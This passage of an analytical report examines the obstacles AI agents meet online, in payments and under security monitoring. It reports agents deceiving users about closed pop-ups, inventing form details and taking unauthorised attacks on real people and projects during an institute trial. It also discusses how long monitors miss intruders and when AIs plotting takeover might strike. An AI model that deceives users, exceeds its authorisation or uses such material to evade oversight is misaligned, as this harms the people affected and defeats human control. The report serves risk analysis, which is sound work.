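*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering food, applying for a job or getting an insurance quote. The test software blocked the final request in each task, so no real orders or applications went out. A person had already completed every task in the same setup, typically in about four and a half minutes.

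Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (33.3%), followed by Qwen 3.5 (26.1%) and GLM-5 (24.2%). GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 3.3%. Sonnet also judged all the runs, but human reviewers gave it a similar score, 34.6%.

Much of the tenfold difference between the best and worst models probably comes from the models themselves, as in *OSWorld 2.0*. GPT-5.4, for example, ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, often after only a few actions. Refusals by websites are more likely to matter in the 68 tasks that no model completed. The researchers inspected 40 of these tasks and found bot checks on Instacart, Zillow, Indeed and several other sites. Other sites required a security code, an email confirmation or billing details at the last step.

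The researchers also read through 26 of Sonnet's failures and labelled the causes, sometimes giving one run more than one label:

| What went wrong | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final click | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It went round in circles on a page that kept changing | 3 |
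| It invented details for a form | 2 |

Bot checks and logins therefore contributed to at most half of these failures. A better model might avoid most of the others. In one of the runs where the agent kept repeating itself, on Airbnb, it took 1,204 actions before it reached the 30-minute limit.

*ClawBench* probably understates the friction from identity checks, because the researchers tried to leave out tasks that required a government identity document or a code sent to a phone. It may overstate the friction from logins, because every run started with an empty browser, whereas people are usually already logged in to the sites they use most.

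In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users chose the tasks. For each of 109 tasks, two models from a set of five attempted it separately, and the user voted for the better attempt and marked the steps that had gone wrong. Three problems stood out in these annotations: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and attempts to go directly to a web address.

DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about having closed pop-ups. It could not process images, so it could not see them, yet it received the highest rating in the users' votes. Each vote only compares two attempts, both of which may have failed.

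### Whether a blocked page counts as a failure

Evaluations of web agents differ in how they score a task when a website blocks the agent. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, examined WebVoyager, an older benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 websites. Its creators tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but some of the sites they chose, including Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show them. Blocked pages counted as failures in three of the 11 published results that Akkil and colleagues compared. The other eight were published without an explanation of how blocked pages were scored.

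The *ClawBench* results give a rough idea of how much this choice matters. Sonnet completed 51 tasks and failed 102. The researchers read 26 of the failures. If bot checks stopped Sonnet in the same share of all 102, those checks blocked about 31 tasks.

| Treatment of tasks blocked by a bot check | Tasks counted as completed | Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as *ClawBench* does | 51 of 153 | 33% |
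| Leave them out | 51 of 122 | 42% |
| Count them as successes | 82 of 153 | 54% |

The sample is small, so these figures are uncertain, and bot checks could plausibly account for anything from a sixth to a half of the failures. The bottom row is also generous, since it assumes that the agent did everything else correctly. But *ClawBench* does treat requests for phone numbers this way. An agent passes if it does every earlier step correctly and then cannot get past a request for a phone number, but it fails if it cannot get past a CAPTCHA.

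Counting blocked tasks as failures can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose websites block one agent from 30% of all tasks and it completes 80% of the rest, while another is blocked from only 10% and completes 65% of the rest. The first agent ranks higher if blocked tasks are left out. If they count as failures, the second ranks higher because it completes 58.5% of all tasks and the first completes 56%.

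In their revised benchmark of 535 tasks, Akkil and colleagues let a person step in when a CAPTCHA appears on a site required for the task. Evaluators may also repeat a run after an outage, a rate limit or a block, but not after a mistake by the agent. The researchers argue that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves is unrealistic and ethically problematic. *ClawBench*, by contrast, requires the agent to attempt CAPTCHAs.

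OpenAI's agent Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. This gap does not measure the effect of blocked pages, because Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that finished on a different website, while OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks. Allowing human help with CAPTCHAs should, if anything, have raised Operator's score. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, but Akkil and colleagues do not report how much of this difference came from blocked pages.

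A blocked page has to count as a failure when predicting whether an operation will succeed, because the bicycle remains unsold. Evaluators should also report blocks separately, so that readers can judge whether a better model would help.

### Retries on a blocked site

*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million lines of logs from a system that used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer research questions. In over 180 cases, the agent treated a persistent block on a site as temporary, used up its retries there without trying another source, and failed the task.

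Pei and colleagues do not report how often the agent met a block in total, so this number is not a failure rate. The models date from 2025. One retry may be reasonable, since some sites show CAPTCHAs only occasionally, but repeated requests can lead a site to impose a rate limit or suspend the account.

Switching to another source can help an agent when retrying doesn't. Suppose a task needs information from five websites, and each has a 5% chance of refusing the agent permanently. The agent then has at most a 77% chance of getting everything, however often it retries. If it can replace each site with one alternative that refuses independently, the limit rises to almost 99%. The benefit is smaller if both sites buy their bot checks from the same company.

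Agents can learn to switch methods when a website blocks them. Pei and colleagues built a system that turns an agent's logs into new instructions for the agent. One version learned to pass the task quickly to a separate search agent when a site denied access, and another learned to look for the information elsewhere. The share of correct answers on one set of 165 questions rose from 33% to 57%, but the system also changed the agent's behavior in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching.

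Switching to another site works for facts that several sites publish, but not when the task depends on one particular site. In *ClawBench*, GLM-5 had to submit a rental application through Zillow. It recognised that a bot check was blocking it and eventually moved to another rental site, where it got no further than the search box. An application there would not have counted, because the task named Zillow. A person looking for a flat might have accepted the alternative, but someone who needs to change an existing order has to go through the shop that has the order.

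### Access for permitted agents

These studies measure agents that use pages meant for people. *ClawBench* told its agents to work only through the browser. Many companies also offer a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly. The company gives an approved customer a key, and the customer's program includes it with each request. The program avoids pop-ups, moving buttons and CAPTCHAs this way, but it may still face rate limits and fees, and the company can withdraw the key.

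Signed agent identities could bring some of these advantages to ordinary websites. The agent's operator keeps a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm which operator sent them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth, in 2025.

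A signature shows who runs the agent, but it does not prove that the agent's task is honest, and the website's owner can still refuse the agent access. The signature may even make it easier to refuse, because the owner no longer has to guess which visitors are agents. Signed identities therefore remove friction only on sites whose owners want the agent's business.

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse from its store after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's view that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon compared this to how food delivery apps deal with restaurants.

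Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon objected on commercial grounds too, because agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. That objection would remain even if Muse identified itself and handled passwords safely.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

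The United States has not yet settled whether a website can use the law to keep AI agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser Comet includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing the accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

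In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that it broke a law against computer fraud. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant acts on the site only when a user directs it to. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

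The appeals court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

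In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of the law against hacking. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

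The August ruling helps companies that offer agents, but it does not guarantee those agents access to websites. The court considered whether Perplexity had probably broken the law, not whether Amazon had to serve Perplexity's assistant. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after the court refused to reconsider. For Muse's users, the block was a persistent failure whose cause only Amazon or Meta could remove.

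## Payments, settlement and the people who can stop them

A shop that accepts an agent's order still has to receive the money, and most payments pass through institutions that can delay or refuse them. International payments usually pass through more of these institutions than domestic ones do.

### The path of a cross-border payment

Suppose a company in Leeds uses an AI agent to pay a supplier in Manila $40,000. The agent enters the order on the bank's website. The bank authenticates the order, for example by sending a security code to the finance manager's phone. This confirms that the order came with the right credentials, but not that the right person used them. The bank then checks the names and addresses in the order against sanctions lists, and looks for signs of fraud or money laundering, such as an unusual amount.

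The bank in Leeds probably has no account at the supplier's bank, so the money goes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks. The banks send each other instructions through SWIFT, a network that carries messages but no money. The money moves at settlement, when the banks or a central bank change the account balances. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier.

| Step | Who can delay or refuse it | Can the sender undo it? |
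|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The company's own managers | Yes, until the bank acts on the order |
| Authentication | The company's bank | Yes, because no money has moved |
| Sanctions and fraud screening | Every bank on the route | Usually, although sanctions law may force a bank to freeze the money |
| Correspondent bank | The correspondent | Only if it has not yet passed the money on |
| Settlement | The operator of the payment system | Usually not |
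| Recall | The supplier's bank, the supplier or a court | This step is the attempt to undo the payment |

Before settlement, a refusal usually only delays the agent, which may be able to correct the order and send it again. After settlement, the sender can only ask for the money back. The supplier's bank may need the supplier's consent or a court order to return it, and the money may already have left the account. A payment to the wrong supplier that was easy to stop can therefore become a fatal failure within hours.

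Each bank screens the payment separately, so each one adds a chance of delay. If four banks each independently held 2% of payments for review, about 8% of payments would be held at least once. A person then has to review the order. An AI can answer a bank's question within a second, but it can't control when a compliance officer reads the answer, and a payment held over the weekend may wait until Monday.

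### Identity checks at banks

Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account. For a person, a bank typically records a name, date of birth, address and identity document number, and checks them against the document or a database. For a company, it also asks who owns and controls the business. It compares the names with sanctions lists, asks what the account is for, and later watches for transactions that don't fit the answer. If it finds one, it may freeze the account or report the transaction to the authorities.

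A company's agent can use the company's account, so these checks hardly affect it. An AI working in secret would need an accomplice or a false identity, as it would for the marketplace's passport check, and the bank could still freeze the account at any time.

The checks work only if staff carry them out properly. In 2016, thieves stole $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh and sent it to four accounts at a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation in the Philippines. According to the Philippine Department of Justice, all four accounts were fictitious (PCIJ, 2020). They dated from May 2015 and went unused until the stolen money arrived.

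### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank keeps much of the country's foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). On 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders totaling $951 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* later attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking team.

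According to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, the most detailed early account, the New York Fed first rejected all 35 of the thieves' orders because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. The thieves added the names and sent the orders again the same day. Five then went through automatically, for a total of $101 million. The Fed blocked the other 30, which were worth $850 million according to a Bangladesh Bank document described in *Bangladesh Bank Says the New York Fed Had a 'Major Lapse'* (Hackett, 2016).

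The first rejection barely hindered the thieves. *The New York Fed Came This Close* (Bentley, 2016) explains that the New York Fed often held up requests because of typing and formatting errors, so incomplete orders did not look like a crime. The orders were unusual in other ways. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none paid an individual, whereas most of the thieves' orders did. But the thieves' orders had passed SWIFT's authentication, and the New York Fed typically looked for unusual patterns only on the day after a payment.

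A coincidence helped stop most of the money. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Neither had anything to do with the theft, but the match led the New York Fed to look at the orders more closely. A person familiar with its handling of the case told Reuters it was a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid the whole $951 million. Even this check was unreliable, because "Jupiter" also appeared in four of the five orders the Fed had already paid.

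The fifth payment, $20 million for a foundation in Sri Lanka, failed because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". Accounts differ on who noticed. Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) reports that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh Bank about the spelling. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against RCBC and others, credits a Sri Lankan bank, which also thought the amount was unusual. The complaint also counts the orders slightly differently, with 36 in the first round and 34 in the second.

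The thieves got less than 9% of the money they had requested, but this was still one of the largest bank thefts on record. This fits Ord's argument, since friction greatly reduced the amount stolen but still left a very large sum. It also supports Elkus, because the thieves needed bank accounts and people in the Philippines to get the money out. But one case can't show how often bank checks stop such a theft, especially when a chance match of names was so largely responsible for stopping the payments.

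### How friction delayed the victims

Friction also worked in the thieves' favour. According to Bangladesh Bank, the four payments to RCBC left the New York Fed within 36 minutes, between 12.26 and 1.02 p.m. on Thursday in New York. They went through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, where transfers are often final as soon as they are sent. It was around midnight in Dhaka, and Bangladesh's weekend was about to begin. The three banks kept different working days:

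| Day in February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank, Dhaka | New York Fed | RCBC, Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Open | Open |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Public holiday |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open |

Tuesday was the first day after the theft when all three banks were open. The New York Fed sent a question about 12 of the orders on Thursday evening, when it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka. The thieves had disabled the printer used for such messages. An official who came in on Friday assumed it had broken down, as it had before, and left the repair for later.

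Staff in Dhaka discovered the theft at about 12.30 p.m. on Saturday. They emailed an address on the New York Fed's website, phoned and sent a fax, but it was the weekend in New York and nobody answered. On Monday they got their SWIFT system working again and asked both the New York Fed and RCBC to stop the payments, but it was a public holiday in Manila.

RCBC froze the four accounts on Friday evening after an employee noticed the transfers, but a senior manager ordered the hold lifted about 45 minutes later. Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC opened the messages at 9.11 a.m. on Tuesday, and that about $58.2 million left the accounts between 10.24 and 11.37. RCBC froze the accounts again that afternoon, when they were almost empty. If Bangladesh Bank's figures are right, more than 70% of the stolen money was still in the accounts on Tuesday morning, and a recall that worked over the weekend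 could have saved it.

The Daily Observer, a newspaper in Dhaka, reported in August 2026 that the Philippine authorities had recovered about $15 million of the stolen money from a casino owner and that $66.4 million was still outstanding. In 2024, a New York appeals court ruled for Bangladesh Bank in its case against RCBC (*NY Supreme Court rules in favour of BB in $81m theft case*, The Business Standard). The following year, a Dhaka court ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC (*Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC*, 2025).

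The New York Fed responded by opening a 24-hour telephone line for the roughly 250 institutions that hold accounts with it. It also agreed with Bangladesh Bank on a "multi-tiered payment authentication system", according to the magazine Financial Advisor. The telephone line reduces friction for theft victims, but the extra authentication probably adds friction to every legitimate payment.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

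On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than five times what Bangladesh Bank later lost, although nobody was attacking Knight. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the fault caused the loss.

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. When customers' orders arrived that morning, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old function.

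The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the server never received this information.

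In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trading continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started the old function as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but most of Knight's trades were binding, so it had to sell the unwanted shares and buy the missing ones. Its orders had also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

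An automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated but had not connected it to the servers, so they kept trading. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Such a limit adds friction on most days, because it may block a legitimate order. Knight needed one because its software was completing nearly 90,000 trades a minute, far too many for anyone to check individually, and an AI agent that trades directly in a market needs one for the same reason.

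### Transactions on a public blockchain

Public blockchains are the closest thing in finance to a system with little friction. A blockchain is a record of accounts that many computers keep in agreement, so a transfer needs no bank's approval. On Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, one transaction can contain several steps, and it is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. Database transactions offer the same guarantee, but a blockchain extends it to programs and accounts that belong to strangers.

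Suppose an agent wants to exchange one digital token for another and repay a loan with the proceeds. It sets a minimum price for the exchange and puts both steps into one transaction. If the price is below the minimum, the whole transaction fails, and the agent still has its original tokens and its debt. It loses only a fee for the network's computing work. With two separate bank transactions, the agent might complete the exchange, receive too little and be unable to repay the loan.

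Atomicity allows people to lend large sums to strangers without collateral. In a flash loan, the borrower receives the money, uses it and repays it within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

Ethereum's balances and programs are public, so the agent can also test a transaction on a copy of the current state without paying a fee. Resending the same transaction is safe because it carries a serial number that the account can use only once, like an idempotency key.

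In the retry formula, atomicity reduces *f*, the share of failures that are fatal, but only for failures the program can detect. If the agent sends tokens to the wrong address, the transfer counts as a success, and no bank can ask for the tokens back. Reversing a transaction becomes practically impossible after about 15 minutes. Ethereum's users undid the effects of a large theft in 2016 by changing the software, but this required broad agreement, and some users kept using the old version.

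A rehearsal also goes out of date quickly. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions about every 12 seconds, and a price may change before the agent's own transaction takes effect. Some traders run programs that watch for pending trades and trade ahead of them, which leaves the agent with a worse price. These traders profit only if the agent's trade goes through, so they are not quite opponents. The agent can protect itself by setting a higher minimum price, but then more of its transactions will fail, and it pays a fee for each failure.

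Intermediaries are involved again when someone exchanges tokens for ordinary money. In most large economies, exchanges must identify their customers and can freeze accounts much as banks can. The companies that issue the main stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze those tokens directly on the blockchain. An AI that bought services only from other software might avoid exchanges, but most landlords and employees want money in a bank account.

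### Payment standards for AI agents

Standards that let AI agents pay for things differ in how much they leave to a person. When OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, the buyer still had to confirm each purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, also lets a buyer sign an instruction in advance, for example to buy a concert ticket if the price falls below $100. The agent can then complete the purchase without the buyer present.

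Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402, a standard for payments between programs. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes how it works. When an AI agent requests a service, the seller's website replies that payment is required. The agent sends a signed payment voucher, and the seller checks it and delivers the service. The seller can collect vouchers and redeem them together later instead of settling every small payment separately.

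Mastercard used x402 in a demonstration of Agent Pay for Machines, a system it introduced in June 2026. A marketing agency gave an agent a budget and asked it to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two companies, for social media research and eight images. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* explains that a business decides what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and the system enforces these limits when they pay. Mastercard has a related system for consumers, which records what the buyer authorised. In one live test, an agent used it to buy a cup of coffee.

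The spending limit is the kind of automatic control that Knight's servers lacked. It caps the loss from a runaway agent, but the agent can still spend the whole budget on the wrong images. A record of the buyer's instructions may help settle a dispute, though it does not guarantee a refund.

Payment systems for AI agents still rely on existing intermediaries. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are developing a common way to identify agents, but each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). A network may therefore recognise an agent and still decline its payment. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win, so an agent may need to support several.

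Agents still make few payments this way. In October 2026, Agent Pay for Machines was still a pilot. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive told investors the number of agent payments was growing every week but was not yet significant. In November, Visa extended its test programme to shops and payment processors, with more than 140 participants.

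An agent without a person or company behind it could make little use of the card networks' systems, because they depend on credentials that a business or bank issues and can withdraw. It might do better with x402, since a program can hold tokens without a bank account. But it would still have to find sellers that accept them, and a stablecoin's issuer could freeze the agent's tokens.

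## Monitoring and the time until a failure is noticed

Almost everything an agent does through software leaves a record. Servers normally record who logged in, when and from which address, whereas a burglar is filmed only if someone has installed a camera. An AI that works against its owners' wishes may therefore leave more evidence than a burglar does. But these records create friction only if a program or a person reads them, detects the problem and acts before the operation is over.

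### From a log entry to a response

Many large organisations send their logs to a security operations centre, a team that looks for intrusions. Software compares the logs with detection rules, such as one that raises an alert when an account logs in from two continents within an hour. It may then remove duplicate alerts and rank the rest. An analyst decides whether each alert has a harmless explanation and passes the serious ones to a more senior colleague. Someone then has to block an account or disconnect a machine, perhaps after asking the people who depend on it.

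Each step can fail or take time. The logs may not cover the machine in question, no rule may match, the alert may wait in a queue, or the analyst may misjudge it. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reconstructs an attack on a badly configured server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an Illinois research centre with a security team of nine.

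| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2021, 03:42 | The attacker connects to the server |
| 03:44 | The monitoring software sends its first alert |
| 07:11 | An analyst recognises the attack and cuts the server off |
| About 08:10 | The team confirms that a file on the server is malicious |
| About 18:00 | The team closes outside access to similar servers |
| 23 December | The team has a copy of the server to examine |

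The break-in did not raise an alert. The first alert after it came when the attacker used the server to probe other machines, and an analyst reacted nearly three and a half hours later. By then the software had sent about 1,100 alerts about this server. The attacker had also set off five alerts a month earlier while looking for a way in, but they were too weak a signal to attract attention.

The centre's team works around the clock, with fewer people at night. In its reports on successful attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during working hours, but staff discovered most of them in working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. Staff found 66% of the attacks on the day the attack began. The investigations that followed took 53 days on average.

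A program can react much faster. From 2020 the centre used a system that automatically blocked the source of certain alerts. It blocked some of the attacker's scanning in the November 2021 attack, and it handled 45% of all network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. The system was meant to act only on clear cases, but Yang and colleagues' figures imply that about two-fifths of the alerts it handled had an acceptable explanation, such as a security company's routine scan. Automatic blocking can therefore cut off an honest agent, much as a bot check can.

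### Why most alarms are false

Alerts wait in queues mainly because so few of them matter, and even a very accurate detector has this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small network with 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and raised a false alarm for only 1 in 1,000 normal events would produce 2 real alarms and about 100 false ones a day. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, because there are about 50,000 normal events for every intrusion.

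If *b* is the share of events that are intrusions, *d* the share of intrusions that the detector catches and *a* the share of normal events that set it off, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

*bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

| Normal events that cause a false alarm | False alarms per day | Real alarms, if the detector catches every intrusion | Real alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
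| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Catching more intrusions hardly changes these percentages, while reducing false alarms changes them a great deal. Axelsson cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm if half of its warnings are false.

The figures from Illinois are more extreme than his example. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre received about 25,000 network alerts a day, and only 0.01% came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% from legitimate activity that matched a rule, so most of the other alerts were not errors. The November 2021 attack seems to have caused nearly all of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, so any other successful attacks in that period triggered very few. Network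 alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, report that overloaded analysts cope by switching off whole categories of alerts, skimming the list by severity or relying on the software's own scores, all of which leave gaps.

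Ranking alerts better can reduce the problem. An average machine at the Illinois centre set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, so a server with 1,100 should stand out. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested simple rules that move an alert up the list if it is severe, rare or irregular, or if the same machine has recently set off many alerts or many different kinds. Across eight data sets, the combined rules ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. Ranking by severity alone achieved 72%, and a random order would achieve 50%.

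At 92%, an average of 8% of the false alerts still come ahead of a real one. In Illinois, nearly 14,000 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking, so if the method worked equally well there, an analyst would have to read about 1,100 false alerts before reaching a real one. The analyst would discover an attack sooner if it set off many alerts, because finding one of them would be enough. Four of the five networks in the study were test networks, so the method may work less well on an ordinary company's network.

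### Monitoring AI agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's cloud platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. Autonomous agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and found a way to reach other users' data.

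A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI does not report what share of the activity the better system flagged or how quickly anyone would have responded. But the difference between the two systems shows that friction depends heavily on what an organisation has installed. The flagged attempts also suggest that retrying is riskier on a monitored system, because each retry may raise *f*, the share of failures that are fatal.

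In July 2026 an incident tested the institute's monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 trials in which agents tried to solve security challenges on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the trials, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

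The agent's actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the trials as they ran, and the problem went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of the 28th, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped all the trials and isolated the machines.

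A maintainer of the software project, whose approval the agent needed, stopped the most serious attempt by refusing the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because of human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most heavily between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Forlini reports this timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

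### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies publish figures for dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies. *Sophos Report* (THISDAY, 2026) gives a median of three days for cases handled by Sophos, another security company.

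The figure is much higher in IBM's annual study of breached organisations. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the mean time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days, the first rise after five years of improvement. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* divides this into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because a few intrusions that last for years raise a mean far more than a median, and because the companies have different customers. Sophos's figure includes organisations that pay it to monitor their networks, and the fall in dwell time was especially clear among them. All the figures exclude undetected intruders.

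A short dwell time can be bad news for the victim, because it may mean that the attacker finished quickly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that 52% of the victim organisations discovered the intrusion themselves, 34% heard about it from an outside party and 14% from the attacker. In ransomware cases, where the attacker wants to be paid, 44% heard about it from the attacker.

Some criminal groups break into a network and then hand their access to another group, which does the main damage. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now prepares the handover in advance. An analyst who reads the first alert after three hours may be far too late. Other intruders, who used one particular backdoor, stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only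 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone by the time they look.

The friction from monitoring therefore depends on how long an operation needs to stay hidden. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, about 1% of intrusions would go undiscovered for 90 days when the median was 14 days, and 60% would when it was 122 days. Real intrusions vary more than this, so more than 1% probably stay hidden for 90 days even with a 14-day median. A theft that takes an hour would usually be over before anyone noticed in either case, although the victim might still recover some of the money.

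### Whether early failures warn everyone

A failure that somebody notices may also make later operations harder. The sceptics who expect early AGI to be full of bugs rely on this when they predict "warning shots", their term for failed attacks by weaker systems.

The argument is that the first attack will come from the AI that most underestimates the task. Suppose 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to seize power, and each estimates how many years it needs to prepare. The correct number is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. If the estimates are independent, the most overconfident AI will attack after about three and a half years on average, long before it is ready. With only three AIs, the first attack would come after a little over eight years on average. Waiting longer also has risks, since the developers might replace the AI or discover its plans.

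The independence assumption is doubtful because a thousand copies of one model would probably make similar estimates. People who see only weak attacks may also conclude that AI attacks are harmless.

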